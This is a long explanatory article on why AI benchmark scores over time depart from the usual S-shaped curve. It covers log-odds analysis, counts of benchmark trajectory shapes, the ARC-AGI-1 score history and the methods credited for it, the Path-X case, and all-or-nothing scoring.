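# AI benchmarks whose scores did not follow the usual S-shaped curve

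## The usual S-shaped curve and the ways scores depart from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, consists of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions that test general knowledge, and a system's score is the share it answers correctly. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and to track progress over time. They usually track progress with a best-score curve, which plots the highest score reported up to each date. This curve can never fall, and it stays flat whether new systems fail to beat the record or nobody tries to beat it.

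Benchmark scores over time are usually pictured as an S-shaped curve. Scores rise slowly while the test is too hard for nearly every system, then quickly, and level off once few unsolved tasks remain. The best scores on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids, and on several Atari video games instead stayed near the bottom for years and then rose sharply. On other benchmarks, scores stopped rising halfway or rose in several stages.

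### Where the S comes from

A few simple conditions can produce an S-shaped curve: scores stay between 0% and 100%, some tasks are harder than others, and the best system's ability rises at a steady rate. If ability and difficulty are single numbers on the same scale, and a system solves every task whose difficulty is below its ability, then the score on any date is the share of tasks with difficulty below the best system's ability. If the difficulties follow a bell-shaped distribution, the score rises slowly at first because few tasks are very easy, then faster as ability passes the many tasks of middling difficulty, and then slowly again when only a few very hard tasks remain.

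Take 100 tasks with an average difficulty of 5, and a best system whose ability is 0 in year 0 and grows by 1 each year. For the bell, use the logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal distribution but leads to a simpler formula. In year *t* the score in percent is

$$\frac{100}{1+e^{-(t-5)}}$$

which gives 1, 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99 for years 0 to 10. Ability grew by the same amount every year, yet the yearly gain in score went from 1 point up to 23 and back down to 1. A steep year on the chart is therefore no evidence, taken alone, of a good year for research.

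The log-odds scale removes this distortion. The log-odds of a score *p* (written as a fraction) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 12% becomes −2. On this scale the example is a straight line that rises by 1 a year, and any change in the pace of progress appears as a bend. The scale fails at 0% and 100%, where the log-odds are minus and plus infinity. A run of zeros therefore gives almost no information about whether ability is rising.

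*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ability does rise steadily. It fitted the same kind of formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula predicts a score of σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ is the logistic function, *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that is larger when the tasks are closer together in difficulty. The fit used no dates, yet the estimated ability of the leading models rose along a nearly straight line, at about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

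That is decent support, though Ho and colleagues assumed the S-shape from the start. Another bounded curve with fatter or thinner tails would have spaced the abilities differently. The line may also bend. When Ho and colleagues allowed one break, the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year around April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer. But their detector also raised false alarms in 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration, so the break is not well established.

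Single best-score curves provide less direct evidence for the S shape than its popularity suggests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted three shapes to the curves of five language-model benchmarks: a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) and a straight line. He chose among them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The logistic curve was best for MMLU and for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The Gompertz curve was best for the programming test HumanEval, though its final level was 104%, which no system can reach. The straight line was best for the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH.

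An S-curve fit much better than a straight line only on GPQA Diamond, with an AIC of 16.7 against 29.6 for the line. On MMLU the figures were 25.9 and 27.0. The middle of an S is nearly straight, so some of these lines may be S-curves whose flat ends the data barely cover, but each curve had only 7 to 10 points, too few to tell. The evidence for an S looks stronger when researchers plot scores against computing power instead of time. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covered 36 model sizes across five orders of magnitude of computing power and found a fairly smooth relationship, consistent with an S-curve.

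### Changing one assumption at a time

The example with 100 tasks also shows how a curve can depart from the usual S shape. Each row of the table after the first changes only one assumption. Scores are rounded percentages.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
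| Tasks of nearly equal difficulty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sudden gain in ability | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 88 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two clusters of difficulty | 0 | 1 | 25 | 49 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 75 | 99 | 100 |
| Pause in ability | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 73 | 88 |
| Ten faulty items | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 24 | 45 | 66 | 79 | 86 | 88 | 89 |

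If the tasks are nearly equal in difficulty, with difficulties still centred on 5 but a quarter of the original spread, the score is zero for four years and then goes from 2 to 98 in two. The systems improve no faster in those two years than before. In log-odds, the true score rises by a steady 4 a year throughout, but the first four values (−20, −16, −12 and −8) all round to a score of zero on a test of 100 tasks, so an observer can't see the early progress.

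*A sudden gain.* The tasks are the same as in the original example, but between years 3 and 4 ability rises by 4 units instead of the usual 1. On a percentage chart the result looks much like the previous case, but the log-odds differ, with yearly steps of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 1. The log-odds scale can therefore in principle distinguish a real surge in ability from a test whose tasks all have about the same difficulty. This requires several scores above zero before the rise, which benchmarks that stayed at the bottom for years are the least likely to have.

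In the two-cluster case, fifty tasks have difficulties close to 2 and the other fifty close to 8. The score reaches 49 by year 3 but only 51 by year 7, as ability rises steadily through the gap between the clusters, where there are no tasks. The same kind of flat stretch appears when task difficulties follow an ordinary bell curve but the best system's ability does not improve between years 5 and 8.

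*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) offers a reason to expect such pauses. It models overall ability as a combination of separate technologies, each with its own S-shaped contribution, so progress levels off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. The paper acknowledges that this levelling-off is an assumption. A curve with two stages could therefore reflect two technologies or, on the two-cluster explanation, the way the test was put together. The curve alone cannot show which explanation is right, but results on other tests can help. If the same systems kept improving on those tests while this score stayed at 50, the tasks probably caused the pause.

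Faulty items lower the ceiling, meaning the highest score a perfect system could get. Suppose ten of the 100 tasks, spread evenly over the range of difficulty, have a wrong answer in the key, so that a correct solution earns nothing. The ceiling is then 90%. The ordinary log-odds rise by only about 0.1 in the last year although ability rose by a full unit, so progress falsely appears to slow. Replacing (1 − *p*) in the formula with (ceiling − *p*) straightens the line again, but this requires knowing the ceiling. With forty faulty items, the curve would level off at 60%, and an observer who believed that 100% was attainable would conclude that research had stalled. Guessing has a similar effect at the bottom of the curve, where it raises the lowest scores. Ho and colleagues point out that a test with four answer options starts at about 25%, not at zero.

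### Jumps, stalls and staged rises

The most important departures from the S are a long low stretch followed by a jump, a stall midway, and a staged rise. A jump is a rise much faster than the benchmark's earlier rate of progress. In a stall, the best score stops rising for a long time while it is still well below the highest score attainable. A staged rise has two or more periods of rapid progress with a stall between them. The label can depend on when the curve is judged. The two-cluster test would count as a stall in year 6 and as a staged rise in year 10.

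Scores can level off near the top of the scale or in the middle, and the terms for these cases have been used loosely. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *stagnated* when its top models' scores are too close to separate statistically, and *saturated* when those scores are also close to the ceiling. Akhtar and Reuel's slides for the paper give the first version of ARC as a case of stagnation that later ended, and mention architectural breakthroughs as the kind of event that can end it. Whether a breakthrough did so for ARC is disputed.

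The distinction is sound but hard to apply, as the paper's index shows. Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, divide it by an estimate of the measurement error to get a ratio *R*, and compute exp(−*R*²). Values near 1 mean that the leaders are effectively tied. To keep very large tests from dominating, they calculate the error using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. On a test of 400 items where the best model scores 60% and the fifth 56%, the index is 0.94, which falls in the band they label "very high saturation" even though the best model still fails 40% of the items.

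This happens because they use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, and they warn that models tied at a low score are a sign of stagnation, not of a solved task. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 had high or very high values. That figure counts benchmarks with tied leaders, not benchmarks with no room left for higher scores. Stagnation in this sense also differs from a stall, because it describes several models at one point in time. Models from five laboratories can have nearly equal scores while all five laboratories improve theirs every few months.

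### How common are the departures?

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt at a count. It covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, taken from Papers With Code, a public repository of published results. Only 1,935 of them had results from three or more different dates. The shape analysis included only best-score curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks. A benchmark can contribute several trajectories, one for each metric that researchers report on it.

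To compare shapes, Ott and colleagues filled in each curve day by day, carrying the last record forward until a new one replaced it. They rescaled every curve so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1, and stretched or squeezed all of them to a common length. A self-organising map, a type of neural network that places similar inputs near one another, then sorted the curves into three clusters:

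| Shape the cluster most resembles | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

More than a fifth of the rescaled curves stay flat and then jump, but the original scores may not have done so. Because rescaling makes every curve run from 0 to 1, a climb from 70% to 72% looks identical to a climb from 5% to 95%, and a two-point improvement after a quiet period can count as a burst. Stretching the curves to a common length also hides whether a quiet period lasted eight months or eight years.

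A deeper problem is that none of the three clusters is S-shaped. An ordinary S-curve can resemble a late burst or an early saturation, depending on which half of it was recorded. Suppose Papers With Code held only years 0 to 5 of the original example. After rescaling, the scores would be 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.22, 0.53 and 1, flat and then steep. If it held only years 5 to 10, they would be 0, 0.47, 0.78, 0.92, 0.98 and 1, steep and then flat. Some of the 241 are surely real jumps, but the published counts don't show how many.

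Ott and colleagues list three possible reasons for a long halt: methods stopped improving, researchers lost interest in the benchmark, or scores reached the ceiling. The "early saturation or stagnation" cluster mixes all three, so its 378 benchmarks include both tests that systems had mastered and tests that people had abandoned. No cluster corresponds to a staged rise, so there is no count of benchmarks with that pattern.

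The five-entry rule, by contrast, can exclude a curve that stayed near zero for years and then jumped to the top, because such a curve may have only two or three record scores. The one-year rule removes benchmarks that systems mastered within months. This is a considerable loss because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The source data also has gaps. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of 365 papers and estimated that Papers With Code held about a third of all record results. Each missing record lengthens a flat stretch and makes the next step look bigger than it was.

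For the rest of their study Ott and colleagues switched to a measure of single steps, which they call relative improvement. If *A* is the first result on a benchmark, *M* the last and *R*ᵢ the record at step *i*, then

$$r_i=\frac{R_i-R_{i-1}}{M-A}$$

The steps on any one benchmark are shares of its total progress, so they always add up to 1, even when that total is small. A step's share also shrinks as later progress adds to the total. On the two-cluster test, the gain from 25 to 49 between years 2 and 3 is 0.48 of all progress if the record ends in year 6, but 0.24 if it ends in year 10. A large *r* therefore means that a step was large relative to the benchmark's progress so far, which does not by itself show a jump.

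These results describe an earlier period of AI research. Ott and colleagues used a Papers With Code export from 30 July 2022, and in their methods section they give mid-2021 as the end of the values they extracted. Both dates are before ChatGPT and well before reasoning models. The count can no longer be repeated in the same way with newer results because Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, although its old data remain public. The 22% is better read as a sign that flat-then-steep curves were not rare than as a rate for today's benchmarks.

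### Four explanations

Counting how many curves have each shape cannot establish what caused the shapes, and there are four possible explanations. Researchers may have found a new method that abruptly raised the ability of the best systems. The design of the test may have shaped the curve, for instance because its builders chose tasks of nearly equal difficulty or left a gap between the easy tasks and the hard ones. The measurement may have changed along the way, so that the early and late scores do not come from the same test under the same conditions. Or the curve may be an ordinary S that is steep or that researchers sampled too seldom to show its middle.

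Design and measurement change are easy to confuse because both concern the test rather than the systems being tested. Design is what the builders fixed at launch: the tasks, how they selected them and the original scoring rule. It applies equally to every point on the curve. A measurement change is a difference between two points on the same curve in the tasks, the rules, the budget, the systems allowed to enter or the harness (the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools). If the builders discard every task that existing systems can solve, the low starting score is due to design. If the organisers raise the spending limit tenfold in year 4 and the record doubles, the new limit is a measurement change, and rerunning the year 3 system under it would show how much of the doubling it accounts for. Finding an effect of design requires examining the tasks themselves,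 because an old system would face the same tasks in a rerun.

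## The view that new methods caused the jumps

The best-known example of a jump attributed to a new method is on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of ARC puzzles. François Chollet, the AI researcher who published the set in 2019, has argued for this explanation, together with the ARC Prize Foundation, which he and Mike Knoop founded to run competitions on the puzzles. In their account, from 2020 to early 2024 AI laboratories enlarged one kind of model, which could store more knowledge as it grew but could not adapt to an unfamiliar task. They say ARC scores rose sharply when researchers found ways to make models adapt.

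### The puzzles and the scoring rule

An ARC task shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and one more input grid whose partner is missing. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and then produce the missing grid. This miniature, invented for illustration, uses letters for colours and dots for black cells:

```
Example 1                     Example 2
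R . G . .     R . G . R       . B G . .     . B G B .
R R G . .  →  R R G R R       B B G . .  →  B B G B B
. . G . .     . . G . .       B . G . .     B . G . B

Test
Y Y G . .
. Y G . .  →  ?
Y . G . .
```

The grey column (G) acts as a mirror, so the answer is the yellow shape plus its reflection. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns and use ten colours. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, describes a real task that also depends on symmetry. After seeing only two examples, the solver must draw a cyan diamond symmetrically around each red line segment in a grid.

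An answer counts only if it matches the correct grid in every cell. In the miniature, an answer with 14 of the 15 cells right scores zero. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, which helps when two rules fit the examples equally well.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind this format. Every task follows a different rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for it. The tasks require no knowledge beyond what young children have, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting. Two people who tried the hidden competition tasks scored 97% and 98%.

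The full set has 1,000 tasks. Chollet published 400 easy ones for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation, and the organisers keep the remaining 200 hidden. They use 100 of these, the private set, to test competition entries, which run without internet access. They use the other 100, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, so those tasks might leak.

### Two score histories

ARC-AGI-1 has two score histories, and only one of them stayed near zero for years.

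| Date | Best system of any kind | Language models prompted directly |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20% | 0% (GPT-3) |
| End of 2023 | 33% | near 0% (GPT-4) |
| November 2024 | 55.5% | 5% (GPT-4o), 14% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 18% (o1-preview) |
| December 2024 | 87.5% (o3-preview) | 87.5% (o3-preview) |

The middle column shows the best score over time. Its first three values come from the competitions, starting with the 20% that a competitor known as icecuber scored to win the first one in 2020. The best score rose slowly over the next three years, from a level already well above zero. Vahdati and colleagues write that the best accuracy stayed below 20% through 2023, which conflicts with the 33% in the competition record and makes the later rise look more abrupt than it was.

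When people describe ARC as unsolved for years, they usually mean the results in the right-hand column, where a language model is given the examples and the test grid as text and writes out its answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) summarizes this history as four years of progress from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. That summary omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, which scored 14% on the same tasks.

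The first reasoning model did not produce a jump either, so if long reasoning caused the jump, its first public version was not enough. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 18%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the testers used the same harness for o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the harness cannot explain the difference in their scores. But o1-preview beat Claude by only four tasks out of 100, and both models scored 21% on the 400 public evaluation tasks.

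Three months later, o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's next reasoning model, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. From then on, the two histories are effectively the same, because the best systems were language models that reason at length.

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the one that had set the record. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (June 2025) reports that the released model scored 60.8% at its high setting. Newer models then passed the old record. Vahdati and colleagues list 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro, 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.0% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, all by February 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for that model in July 2026.

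On the log-odds scale, the best-system curve rose by about 0.7 between 2020 and the end of 2023, or roughly 0.2 a year. It then rose by 0.9 in the eleven months to November 2024, and by 0.9 again in the six weeks to o3-preview's lower score. If ability had risen steadily, on tasks with an ordinary bell-shaped spread of difficulty, the curve would have risen by equal amounts in equal periods. The acceleration therefore favours a real gain in ability, if the scores are comparable. But the last rise also involved a different set of hidden tasks and a much larger budget.

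### How the credited methods work

The methods Chollet credits all rely on test-time adaptation, meaning the system does extra work on each new task it is given. The oldest is brute-force program search. A programmer writes a library of basic grid operations, such as rotating a grid, cropping it or recolouring an object. For each task, the computer combines these operations into short programs and runs each one on the example inputs. If a program reproduces all the example outputs exactly, the computer runs it on the test input and submits the result.

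The number of possible programs grows quickly with their length, so this method works only when the rule is short. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 programs of two steps, 1 million of three and 100 million of four. The 2020 winner used this method, and according to Chollet and colleagues, most of the progress over the next few years came from better libraries of operations.

A language model can guide the search. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had GPT-4o read the examples of each task and write thousands of candidate programs in Python. An interpreter ran the candidates on the example inputs, and GPT-4o then tried to repair the most promising failures. The final answer came from programs that did well on the examples.

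Greenblatt's system scored 43% on the semi-private set, compared with 5% for GPT-4o prompted directly. This comparison is unusually good evidence for the method view because both results used the same underlying model, although they used different amounts of computing. Chollet and colleagues estimate that an approach like Greenblatt's could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, and they conclude that a search method's score means little unless the amount of computing is also reported.

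Test-time training produces a separate variant of a model for each task by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It starts with a language model, usually one already trained on many ARC-like tasks. When a new task arrives, the system makes extra versions of its examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours. It briefly trains the model on these, without using the hidden answer, so that the model gets better at producing the example outputs. The adjusted model then predicts the missing grid.

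The competition team MindsAI pioneered test-time training on ARC in 2023 and used it to reach 55.5% in November 2024. The team chose not to publish its code, so the first prize went to another team, the ARChitects, with 53.5%. The ARChitects also used test-time training, and they chose between candidate answers by favoring grids that the model kept producing when the puzzle was rotated or otherwise altered.

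Direct prediction and program search solved noticeably different puzzles. According to Chollet and colleagues, the best entries that used only one method scored about 40%, and the leading scores came from combining the two. Part of the jump therefore came from combining methods that each scored well below the record on their own.

The last method is long reasoning. A reasoning model writes out a chain of steps in which it can propose a rule, test it against the examples and try another if it doesn't fit. OpenAI has said that it trained its o-series models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to good results. During the test, the model's text grows but its weights stay fixed. A system can also run many chains on the same puzzle and take the most common answer. ARC Prize tested o3-preview with 6 samples per task for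 its lower score and 1,024 for the higher one.

Chollet regarded o3-preview's reasoning as another program search, in which each chain of thought is a program written in ordinary language. OpenAI had not published how the system worked, so he could only speculate that a second model judged the chains and guided the search.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) also describes two small networks that do their task-specific learning at test time. One, the Tiny Recursive Model, has 7 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial language model, and scored 45%. It starts with a draft answer and a separate internal working state. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the working state several times and then revises the draft.

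The other network, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and no prior training. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and learns to describe that puzzle's grids as briefly as possible, on the principle that the shortest description is likely to capture the rule. It solved 20% of the evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

### The argument and its main piece of evidence

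In Chollet's explanation, a language model is a large store of small programs. A prompt retrieves the program that fits best and the model runs it, which is enough for familiar kinds of problems. An ARC task, however, needs a program that is not in the store, so the system has to assemble one from stored parts while working on the puzzle. A bigger model has a bigger store but still has no way to assemble new programs. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote when o3-preview's scores came out.

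Chollet's explanation predates the jump. When he released ARC in 2019, he suggested solving it by having a neural network guide a program search, and he described the idea in detail in a 2020 talk. The prediction deserves some credit. But as Chollet and colleagues acknowledge, guided search was not clearly better than brute-force search by the end of 2024, when both scored in the 40% range on comparable budgets. The method in o3-preview did score higher, but it writes plans in ordinary language, which no interpreter can run and check. Chollet himself pointed out that this differs from his proposal.

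The strength of brute-force search is a problem for the view that new methods caused the jumps. Agnis Liukis, who competed under the name alijs, reached 40% with it and came third in 2024. The best competition score rose by about 35 points between 2020 and November 2024, and better brute-force search was enough to gain 20 of them. Vahdati and colleagues state that all of the top 50 teams in 2024 scored above 40% and used some form of test-time adaptation. The official results contradict the claim about scores, since the fourth-place team had 37%.

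Brute-force search is also test-time adaptation, because it builds a new program for each puzzle. So adaptation was not new in 2024. The best system had used it to score 20% in 2020, the year GPT-3 scored zero. A narrower claim fits the record better, that the jump came when researchers combined adaptation with large pretrained models. This accounts for both score histories, since the best systems always adapted, while directly prompted models only began to with o1-preview.

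The main evidence for the claim is a contrast between systems that adapt and those that do not. At the end of 2024, Chollet and colleagues reported that no model that predicted the output grid directly, without being retrained during the test, had scored above 11%. They took the gap between this figure and the scores above 50% as proof that the older way of using neural networks could not handle new tasks.

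The 11% figure was already too low when they published it. Their own leaderboard lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted directly, at 14% on the semi-private tasks and 21% on the public ones. They may have meant only competition entries, because commercial models could not run on the private set.

Vahdati and colleagues say adaptation adds about 20 to 30 points over a frozen model, citing work by Ekin Akyürek's team, whose test-time training system they list at 47.1%. Subtracting that gain leaves a frozen model at roughly 17% to 27%. The contrast remains after this correction, but it is between about 20% and 50% rather than 11% and 50%.

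Ordinary language models still scored far below reasoning models in mid-2025. In ARC Prize's June 2025 results, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 5.5% and 4.4%, against 60.8% for o3. xAI's Grok 3 Mini, which is much smaller than the company's Grok 3 but reasons before it answers, scored 16.5% on its lowest setting, three times Grok 3's score. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) states that the newest models without test-time adaptation still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, but it gives no score with that statement.

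Taken literally, however, the claim about frozen models is now false. Reasoning models also predict the grid directly, without being retrained during the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% this way, and o1-preview was already above 11% in September 2024. The contrast holds only if long reasoning counts as adaptation.

Counting it as adaptation is reasonable, since the model does far more work on each new puzzle than a plain language model does. But if a high ARC score is the evidence that a system adapts, using adaptation to explain the score is circular. Researchers already disagree about how to classify the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a system from 2025. Vahdati and colleagues class it as a direct predictor, in which case its 40.3% would break the old limit even without long reasoning. Chollet and colleagues group it with the networks that learn each task at test time, in which case it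 supports their view.

The same survey lists a direct predictor from 2023 at 80%, twice the limit of about 40% that its text gives for such systems. The predictor may have scored that high because it was tested on an easier selection of tasks. Vahdati and colleagues found that systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks averaged 66%, compared with 39% for the others.

A fairer test would run one model on the same puzzles with and without long reasoning. The prediction would be clear in advance, so nobody would have to decide afterwards what counts as adaptation. Greenblatt's result with GPT-4o is close to such a test for program search, and it favours the method view by a wide margin, though the reservation about computing still applies.

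Even so, the type of method explains only part of a system's score. In Vahdati and colleagues' comparison, systems that search for an explicit program score between 2% and 79.3%. The standard deviation within that type is 27 points, while the average difference between types is about 15. The papers tested different selections of tasks, which inflates the spread, but how well a team carried out a method clearly mattered a great deal.

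### Prize money and attention

The jump in the competition scores also coincided with a large increase in prize money. The 2020 competition offered $20,000, the 2022 and 2023 competitions offered $100,000 each, and ARC Prize 2024 offered more than $1 million. Perhaps higher scores had been possible for years, but too few capable people had tried to achieve them.

The number of competitors counts against this. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 913 teams entered in 2020 and 1,430 in 2024, an increase of little more than half, while the money grew about fiftyfold. The best team in 2020 solved a fifth of the tasks. People outside the competition could also have found a better method, but many people were already working on ARC by then.

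Team counts are a poor measure of effort, though. A team may be one student working for a weekend or several engineers working for five months. Chollet and colleagues knew of seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were working on ARC by the end of 2024, and some start-ups had changed their plans to work on it. Only teams that published their code could win the prize. MindsAI kept its version of test-time training secret, but its success led many other teams to develop their own, and two of the best resulting systems became public. Vahdati and colleagues credit the competition with setting off the rapid progress of 2024.

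It is plausible that money and attention caused the jumps, but this conflicts with the method view less than it first appears to. Money and attention can solve puzzles only by leading people to build better systems, and here they led people to test-time training and guided search. A view that truly contradicted the method view would have to hold that effort alone was enough, even with the methods of 2020. Liukis's 40% gives some support to that claim, but only for scores up to 40%.

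The $1 million prize, which opened in June 2024, can explain only some of the gains. MindsAI began test-time training in 2023 and already held the record of 33% at the end of that year. It is unclear how much of that score came from test-time training, because Chollet and colleagues write that all the top approaches before 2024 relied on program search. The rise to 87.5% in December 2024 came from OpenAI's o3-preview, which was ineligible for the prize because OpenAI did not publish its code.

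Entrants competing for a prize of the same size in 2020 would also have had fewer tools. The ARChitects started from a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, and Greenblatt used GPT-4o, neither of which existed in 2020. CompressARC is the exception, because it uses a network of 76,000 parameters with no pretraining and needs nothing that was unavailable in 2020. A lack of ideas or attention therefore explains its late arrival better than a lack of computing power. It scored 20%, so an earlier CompressARC would only have matched the 2020 record.

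### When training gets mistaken for method: Path-X

A new method usually arrives with new training, so people can credit the method for gains that came from the training. This happened with Path-X, part of the Long Range Arena, which Tay, Dehghani and colleagues published in 2020 to test models that read long sequences.

Each Path-X item is a 128-by-128-pixel picture of two dots and a tangle of dashed curves. The model has to decide whether one of the curves joins the dots. It receives the picture as a single sequence of 16,384 pixels, so it must relate values thousands of steps apart. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and none of the models that Tay and colleagues tested did better. Most were variants of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

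About a year later, *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced a new architecture called S4. S4 updates an internal state of fixed size as it reads a sequence, and its designers chose the starting values so that this state holds a compressed summary of everything read so far. It scored 88% on Path-X, and 96% after a later revision. The best score had been at chance until then, so the jump is about as clear a case for the method view as a best-score curve can provide.

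Amos, Berant and Gupta then repeated the comparison in *Never Train from Scratch* (2024). Earlier researchers had started each model from random weights and trained it only on the yes-or-no answers. Amos and colleagues kept the Transformer but first pretrained it to predict missing or upcoming pixels in the task's own pictures, without using any answers or outside data. They then trained it to say whether the dots were connected. The Transformer's score rose from chance to about 88%.

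S4's lead on Path-X thus shrank from 46 points to about 8, though S4 had reached its 96% without the extra stage. S4 was also the first to solve the task, so it did cause the jump in the historical sense. But the Transformer had long failed mostly because of how researchers trained it. A best-score curve jumps at the first change that is sufficient, and it cannot show that another change would have worked too.

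Path-X shows that the date of a jump is weak evidence about which part of a new system caused it. Identifying the cause takes an experiment that changes one part and keeps the others fixed, as Amos and colleagues did. Path-X does not show that methods are unimportant, because pretraining is itself a method.

The ARC systems changed several things at once. The leading test-time training entries were first trained on large amounts of artificial ARC-like data, and one available collection had 400,000 tasks. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize published the scores without testing a version that lacked this training. More recently, Chollet and colleagues have concluded that newer reasoning models are familiar enough with ARC-like data to gain an advantage, but the researchers cannot measure its size.

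CompressARC is the only system described here that avoids this doubt, because it uses no data other than the puzzle it is solving. Its 20% score shows that adaptation can solve some ARC tasks without any earlier training. The leading systems score higher, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better adaptation and how much from better preparation.

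## The view that the design of the test made the curve

On this view, the best systems improved at a steady rate, but the benchmark's tasks and scoring rules, fixed at launch, made their scores stay flat and then rise steeply. Benchmark builders can cause this by scoring long tasks as all or nothing, keeping only tasks that current systems fail, or choosing tasks of similar difficulty.

### When every step has to succeed

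Suppose a task takes seven steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*⁷.

| Success at each step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the whole task | 0.8% | 2.8% | 8.2% | 21% | 48% |

If a task requires seven correct steps, and the success rate at each step rises from 50% by 10 points a year, the score on the whole task rises by 2 points in the first year and by 27 in the fourth. On a test of 100 such tasks, a system that gets half of its steps right would probably solve one task or none, so it would look no better than a system that can do nothing.

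In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores no points before reaching the first key. To get it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a hanging rope, jump from the rope to a ledge on the right, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull, climb a third ladder and jump for the key. A player who makes the first six moves and then falls scores the same as one who stands still. A random player who managed each move one time in ten would get the key about once in ten million tries.

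This explains why scores began at zero, but not why they later rose. Under the formula, scores rise only if *p* increases. A learning program improves its moves by discovering which ones earn points, so if it never earns any, *p* stays the same. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017) lists Montezuma's Revenge among five Atari games in which exploration is both difficult and crucial. Its method gives the program a bonus whenever it reaches a screen with features it has rarely seen. In effect, the program gets partial credit during training for the moves that lead to the key. The game's own scoring stays the same, so the rise still depends on a change of method.

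ARC fits the formula less well. One wrong cell fails the whole grid, but the cells are far from independent, because a system that has found the rule will usually get every cell right. The formula applies better to parts of ARC-AGI-2, the harder set that followed ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which the solver places objects one after another and each position depends on the one before, so an early mistake makes every later placement wrong.

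If the log-odds of success at each step rise steadily, all-or-nothing scoring makes the log-odds of the overall score rise more and more slowly. Suppose success at each step starts at 50% and its log-odds rise by 1 every year. The score on the seven-step task is then 1, 11, 41, 71, 88 and 95% in successive years, and its log-odds rise by 2.8, 1.7, 1.3, 1.1 and 1.0. The best-system curve on ARC-AGI-1 instead sped up on this scale in 2024, so all-or-nothing scoring is a poor explanation for that acceleration. It may better explain the long run of low scores from directly prompted language models.

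### Do the jumps vanish with partial credit?

The best-known dispute about scoring concerns jumps that appear as models get larger, not as time passes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these abilities looked sudden only because of the scoring.

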